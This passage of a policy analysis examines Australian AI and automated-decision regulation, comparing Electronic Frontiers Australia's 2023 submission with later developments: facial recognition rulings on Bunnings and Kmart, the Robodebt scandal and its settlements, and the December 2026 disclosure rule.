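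Australia has instead banned particular harmful uses of AI. In its 2026 priorities, the Australian Government pointed to criminal offences for sharing sexually explicit deepfakes without consent, and its work on banning "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of people. These measures show that Australia can prohibit abuses of AI without a bill of rights, but the government has to deal with each abuse separately, often after it has hurt people.

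### Facial recognition in shops

Most of the legal argument over facial recognition in Australia has been about shops, which the EU-style ban on police use would not cover. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation normally needs consent to collect biometric information, but there are exceptions, including one for dealing with suspected unlawful activity.

Bunnings, the country's largest hardware retailer, used facial recognition in 62 stores between 2018 and 2021 to compare shoppers' faces with a watchlist. In November 2024 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, found that Bunnings had breached the Act. The company appealed to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can replace a regulator's decision with its own. On 4 February 2026 the tribunal ruled that Bunnings had not needed consent. According to Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial* (2026), the company could rely on the exceptions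 because it had evidence of repeated violence, threats and serious theft in its stores.

Bunnings won on some points, but the tribunal agreed with the Commissioner that the company had failed to notify customers properly, a finding the OAIC stressed in its statement on the decision. The tribunal also said Bunnings should have completed a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment.

Kind had reached a similar conclusion about Kmart in August 2025. The OAIC's *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited* (2025) examined a facial recognition system used to detect refund fraud. Kmart relied on the exception for suspected unlawful activity, but Kind found that it could not reasonably have believed the benefits outweighed the loss of privacy. iTnews' *Kmart Australia's use of facial recognition breached privacy* reports that the system collected sensitive information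 from everyone who entered and that Kmart had less intrusive ways to tackle fraud. Wesfarmers, which owns Kmart, said refund-related incidents had since risen sharply.

The two cases suggest that a retailer's reason for scanning matters a great deal, and that violence against staff is a stronger justification than refund fraud. But Commissioner Kind decided the Kmart case before the tribunal ruled on Bunnings, so the comparison is not a settled rule. Even her original decisions "do not impose a ban", she said in a statement quoted in TheLawyerMag's *Privacy commissioner faults Kmart's facial recognition technology use to fight refund fraud*.

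On 1 December 2026 Bunnings announced that it would bring facial recognition to most of its Australian stores, starting in South Australia in February 2027. Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers’ faces across Australia* (2026) reports that the company recorded 8,066 threatening, aggressive or violent events in 2025–26 and that it will delete images within two seconds if they match nobody on its watchlist. The OAIC warned other retailers not to treat the tribunal's decision as a "green light".

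EFA's chair, John Pane, called the plan "overreach". He argued that ordinary cameras already help to investigate crime, that false matches could lead security staff to approach innocent shoppers, and that the system treats every customer as a suspect. Deleting images quickly reduces the risk of a data breach, which was one of EFA's worries in 2023. But the system still has to scan everyone to find the few people on the list, so Pane's last objection remains.

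The draft privacy bill would keep the consent rule for biometric templates, with exceptions, and add the "fair and reasonable" test. It would regulate facial recognition in shops case by case, whereas EFA called for a ban in broader terms in 2023.

Police have also begun using the technology in a way that EFA's list would have restricted. In June 2026, Western Australian police started a live facial recognition trial from a marked van, according to *Western Australia privacy commissioner not consulted on police facial recognition trial* (McConvey, 2026). Under EU-style rules, the trial's legality would depend on whom the police were looking for and who had authorised the search.

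## What did EFA want on transparency, and who should answer for harm?

EFA wanted developers to record where their training data came from, and it wanted a person to answer for whatever an AI system does. It demanded the most from the government, which it thought should compensate people harmed by its automated systems and also pay them exemplary damages. A rule requiring organisations to disclose significant automated decisions starts on 10 December 2026. Australia still has no general compensation scheme for people harmed by such decisions.

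### Opaque systems and data provenance

EFA's answer on transparency, under question 9, is mainly about "black box" systems, whose workings are too complex or too well hidden for anyone to tell how they reached a result. If a flaw or bias in such a system harms someone, the victim may be unable to trace the cause. EFA concluded that the more opaque a system is, the less risk anyone should accept from it. On this principle, a bank might be free to assess small loans with a simple scorecard but have to meet a stricter standard if it used a neural network.

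The principle is sensible but incomplete. EFA did not say how to measure opacity or where to set the threshold. Disclosure also solves the problem only when a system is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, not when nobody fully understands it.

EFA took its proposal on data provenance from a 2017 joint statement by the US and European policy committees of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. The builders of an algorithm would keep a description of how they collected the training data and examine the biases this might have introduced. For instance, if a company had trained a diagnostic model only on patients at city hospitals, a rural clinic could learn this from the record and know to test the model before using it.

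EFA said little about enforcement. In response to Question 9, on how the government could make transparency compulsory, EFA recommended "some guidelines". It did not say who would check the records, whether the public could see them, or what would happen to a company that kept none. This gap is odd because EFA dismissed the AI Ethics Principles as unenforceable in the same submission. EFA used one of the seven principles in the ACM statement. Another, auditability, would have helped, since it says developers should record their models, data and decisions so that others can audit them when they suspect harm.

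The small trials that EFA proposed under question 11 were also a transparency measure, because those running them would have to publish the failures. Otherwise a vendor could run ten trials and publicise only the two that went well. EFA wanted Australians to use the findings to judge whether a technology deserved more public money. In its interim response, the Australian Government reported calls for "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test products under relaxed rules with safeguards. These are superficially similar to EFA's trials, but EFA did not suggest relaxing any rules.

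### Who is responsible?

Electronic Frontiers Australia wrote that responsibility for AI "should always sit with a person, not a tool". It supported this with Elise Bant's theory of corporate intention, "systems intentionality". It also paraphrased the management theorist Stafford Beer: "the purpose of a system is what it does".

Taken literally, Beer's maxim would make every accident intentional. Bant's theory instead lets a court consider which system a company chose and how it ran it, so the court can distinguish a company that keeps a billing program after learning that it overcharges people from one that switches it off. EFA needs Bant's theory to support its argument. It also needs to explain who is responsible when one company builds a system, another adapts it and an official approves its use. In response to Question 20, on whether duties should fall on developers, deployers or both,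 EFA criticised both without dividing responsibility between them.

Recommendation 5 of EFA's submission would bind private organisations that act for the government to all the rules that bind the government. EFA said governments should not be able to avoid limits on their conduct by "hiring mercenaries to do their dirty work". It argued that the line between government and business is often unclear, because governments compel companies to collect information for law enforcement, buy surveillance data that they could not lawfully collect themselves, and outsource services. One of its examples was the US military's purchase of location data from ordinary phone apps.

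This makes sense for a company that runs a welfare service. EFA would also cover phone companies that the law compels to keep customer records, and there the rule is harder to apply. Freedom of information law, for example, would be an odd fit for a whole phone company, so the rule would have to apply only to its work for the state.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Robodebt is the main example behind EFA's views on accountability. Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015, the government's Robodebt program compared the income people reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency, with annual totals from the tax office. Where the figures did not match, the government asked people to explain, sometimes years later. If they did not reply or could not find old payslips, the program spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a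 debt from the average.

Suppose a woman works for half the year, earning $2,000 a fortnight and claiming no benefits. She then loses her job and receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight. Under simplified rules, she can earn $150 a fortnight without reducing her benefit, and loses 50 cents of it for each dollar she earns above that.

| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| First 13 fortnights | Earns $2,000 each, no benefit | Earns $1,000 each, no benefit |
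| Last 13 fortnights | Earns nothing, correctly receives $600 each | Earns $1,000 each, so should have received only $175 |
| Debt | $0 | 13 × $425 = $5,525 |

She reported everything correctly, but the program still calculates that she owes $5,525. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady incomes, and many people on unemployment benefits have irregular work.

In 2017 members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal and kept the scheme running. It conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, and promised refunds in May 2020. In June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement of $112 million on top of the refunds. He found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected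 about $751 million of it.

The Royal Commission, led by Catherine Holmes, reported on 7 July 2023, while the consultation EFA responded to was open. Holmes called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal. Before the scheme began, government lawyers had advised that averaging did not comply with the law.

Evidence from the Commission helped victims reopen the class action. They now alleged misfeasance in public office, a deliberate or reckless abuse of public power. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million, and the court approved the deal in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, most of which appears to be debts it cancelled or refunded.

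AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people would receive compensation free of tax and income tests. Parliament passed the necessary law in September, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a parliamentary tracking site. In late August, Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reported that the company that funded the class action had gone to the appeals court over its own payout.

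### Would either approach have stopped it?

Guardrails written for AI would probably have missed Robodebt, because it applied arithmetic that people had specified. The final EU AI Act does not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people, and the guardrails that the Australian government proposed in 2024 were also limited to AI. The 2023 discussion paper had a wider scope, which would have included Robodebt.

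If the guardrails had applied, testing could have exposed the problem quickly, because an official who checked a sample of the debts against payslips would have found false ones. But many guardrails depend on an organisation assessing itself honestly, and in this case the government went ahead despite its own lawyers' advice.

EFA's rule about opacity would not have helped much with Robodebt either. Robodebt's method was easy to understand once someone explained it, so by EFA's test it was not especially risky. Data provenance is more promising, although the ACM principle is about training data and Robodebt had none. If officials had kept a similar record of the data they fed into the program, it would have shown that the tax office collected annual totals, which cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

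Robodebt gives mixed support to EFA's preference for general law. The scheme was unlawful under existing law, so Parliament did not need a new statute to prohibit it. But it still ran for about four years, including more than two after the first tribunal rulings.

Compensation without litigation, which EFA proposed in recommendation 6, could have helped Robodebt's victims much sooner. But someone has to decide that a system has failed, and a government that denies its scheme is unlawful will also deny that it owes compensation. The proposal therefore needs an independent body with the power to decide, which EFA did not suggest. Holmes considered a compensation scheme for Robodebt and advised against it, because people had suffered in such different ways that assessing each case would be extremely expensive. She thought the money would do more good as higher welfare payments. A flat payment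 for each false debt would be cheaper, but someone who cleared up the debt in a day would receive the same amount as someone who had a breakdown.

Systems intentionality might have strengthened the first class action. Murphy did not think the evidence then available showed that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and he considered a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. Under Bant's approach, the victims could have pointed to the decision to keep the system running after the tribunal ruled against it. But Bant developed her theory for corporations, and misfeasance depends on what particular officials knew or recklessly ignored. Courts would have to extend the theory before it could help people in a similar case against the state.

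### Should taxpayers pay exemplary damages?

EFA's argument for recommendation 7 is about incentives. It thought the government made "risk weighted" decisions that benefited itself or a few private interests while ordinary people bore the losses. If the worst outcome is having to return the money, the government risks little by trying an unlawful debt collection scheme. Exemplary damages would make such a scheme more expensive.

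Australian courts can already award exemplary damages against governments for some wrongs. In *New South Wales v Ibbett* (2006), the High Court upheld an award over police misconduct, partly because it could show senior officials the need to train and discipline their officers. Courts normally reserve such awards for conscious and contemptuous disregard of someone's rights. But as worded, EFA's recommendation would entitle anyone harmed by a government system to exemplary damages, even if the harm came from an honest mistake, although EFA said the amount should reflect how serious the failure was.

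The main objection to punishing a government through the courts is that the wrong people would pay. The money comes from taxpayers, including the victims, and the ministers and officials responsible may have left years before. When a company is punished, its owners lose money and can replace the managers. An award against a government also leaves less for public services, and an agency that expects punishment as well as a compensation bill has more reason to hide a fault.

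Damages would have some deterrent effect, since Robodebt was a savings measure and departments care about their budgets, but they would deter less if the bill arrived a decade later. Penalties for individuals would be better targeted, though they can also come too late. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times over Robodebt, but it could not penalise those who had already left. Compensation is the stronger half of EFA's proposal, because it helps victims whether or not it deters anyone. Exemplary damages are easier to defend if courts reserve them for deliberate or reckless conduct.

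### What the government offered

In January 2024 the Australian Government accepted some of EFA's points about transparency, though only as possibilities. The guardrails it was considering "could include" public reporting on a system's limitations and on the data used to train it, which is close to EFA's provenance proposal. The government used "data provenance" in a different sense when it said it wanted to look at voluntary "watermarking or similar data provenance mechanisms". These help people identify what an AI system has produced, but a watermark does not show how the developer collected the training data.

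The government's options for accountability were training for developers and deployers in certain settings, and designated roles with responsibility for AI safety. A designated role fits EFA's view that a person should be responsible, but it creates no remedy for the victim. The government also mentioned reforms it had agreed to after the Robodebt Royal Commission, which would make automated decisions that use personal information more transparent. It acknowledged that "more work is needed" on responding to harms after they occur, but its next steps did not include a compensation scheme.

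EFA and the government also had different ideas about trust. The government expected that highlighting the benefits of AI would "boost community confidence", though it also wanted regulation that builds trust. In answer to the consultation's question on trust, EFA said the government "must first demonstrate that it is trustworthy", and thought it had a great deal of work to do. In the Department of Finance's *Statement from Data and Digital Ministers*, federal, state and territory ministers later committed to being "exemplars" in the safe use of AI. EFA had already asked the government to lead by example, but it also wanted "swift" consequences when the government failed.

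### The December 2026 disclosure rule

The new disclosure rule comes from the same 2024 Act that created the privacy tort. According to the OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), it applies when three conditions are met:

- an organisation or agency has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it
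- the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests
- the program uses personal information about that person.

The privacy policy must then describe the kinds of personal information that go into the program and the kinds of decisions it makes or contributes to. This requirement covers programs that follow fixed rules as well as AI, as EFA would have wanted. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that even a spreadsheet with automated formulas can count, and that a person's sign-off does not automatically exempt a decision.

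The rule would almost certainly have covered Robodebt. But the government could probably have complied by stating that it used tax and income data to identify welfare debts. HopgoodGanim Lawyers note that organisations do not generally have to disclose exactly how an algorithm works, so the policy might never have mentioned averaging. The rule also does not require anyone to describe how they collected training data.

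People will also have to find the privacy policy themselves. The OAIC points out that the rule does not require organisations to notify the people affected, and gives them no right to contest a decision or ask for more information. Western Australia has a stronger law, which took effect for its public bodies in July 2026 and requires them to notify people, explain on request how they use automation, and let people ask for a human to intervene.

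Agencies may not disclose much without pressure. In October 2025 the OAIC reviewed 23 federal agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions. Only 17% disclosed in their freedom of information material that they automated decisions. Another 9% were probably doing so without disclosing it there, and the OAIC could not tell whether the remaining 74% were.

Unlike EFA's provenance guidelines, the disclosure rule comes with enforcement. Neely (2026) writes in *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure* that a policy with missing content can bring penalties of up to $66,000, even if nobody has complained or suffered harm. The OAIC (2026) announced on 3 December that it had issued its first infringement and compliance notices under its new powers. Those notices cannot concern the disclosure rule, which had not yet started, but they suggest that the regulator is willing to use the powers.

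### Automated decisions in government

Holmes had recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with clear ways to seek review and algorithms open to independent experts. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on reform from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026, the Australian Government made it a priority to "develop a framework to better regulate" automated decisions in federal agencies. *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (Carolino, 2026) helps establish that date. The announcement did not include a draft law or a timetable, or mention compensation.

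Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September. According to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to assess the risks before automating significant decisions and give affected people a meaningful explanation. The bill would also create a public register of systems, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman could audit. This would have been far more useful against Robodebt than a line in a privacy policy, because an auditor could have examined the averaging method. The summary does not include compensation or exemplary damages, and the bill had not passed when OPAX recorded it.

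The government has been restarting another automated welfare system, the targeted compliance framework. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reported on 20 October that some of its most severe penalties would resume the following week. The government had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to implement social security policy. The employment department said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving guidance and training. Advocates for welfare recipients objected that the department had not shown how it had fixed the unfair and unlawful decisions. EFA had asked for much the same kind of proof in 2023.
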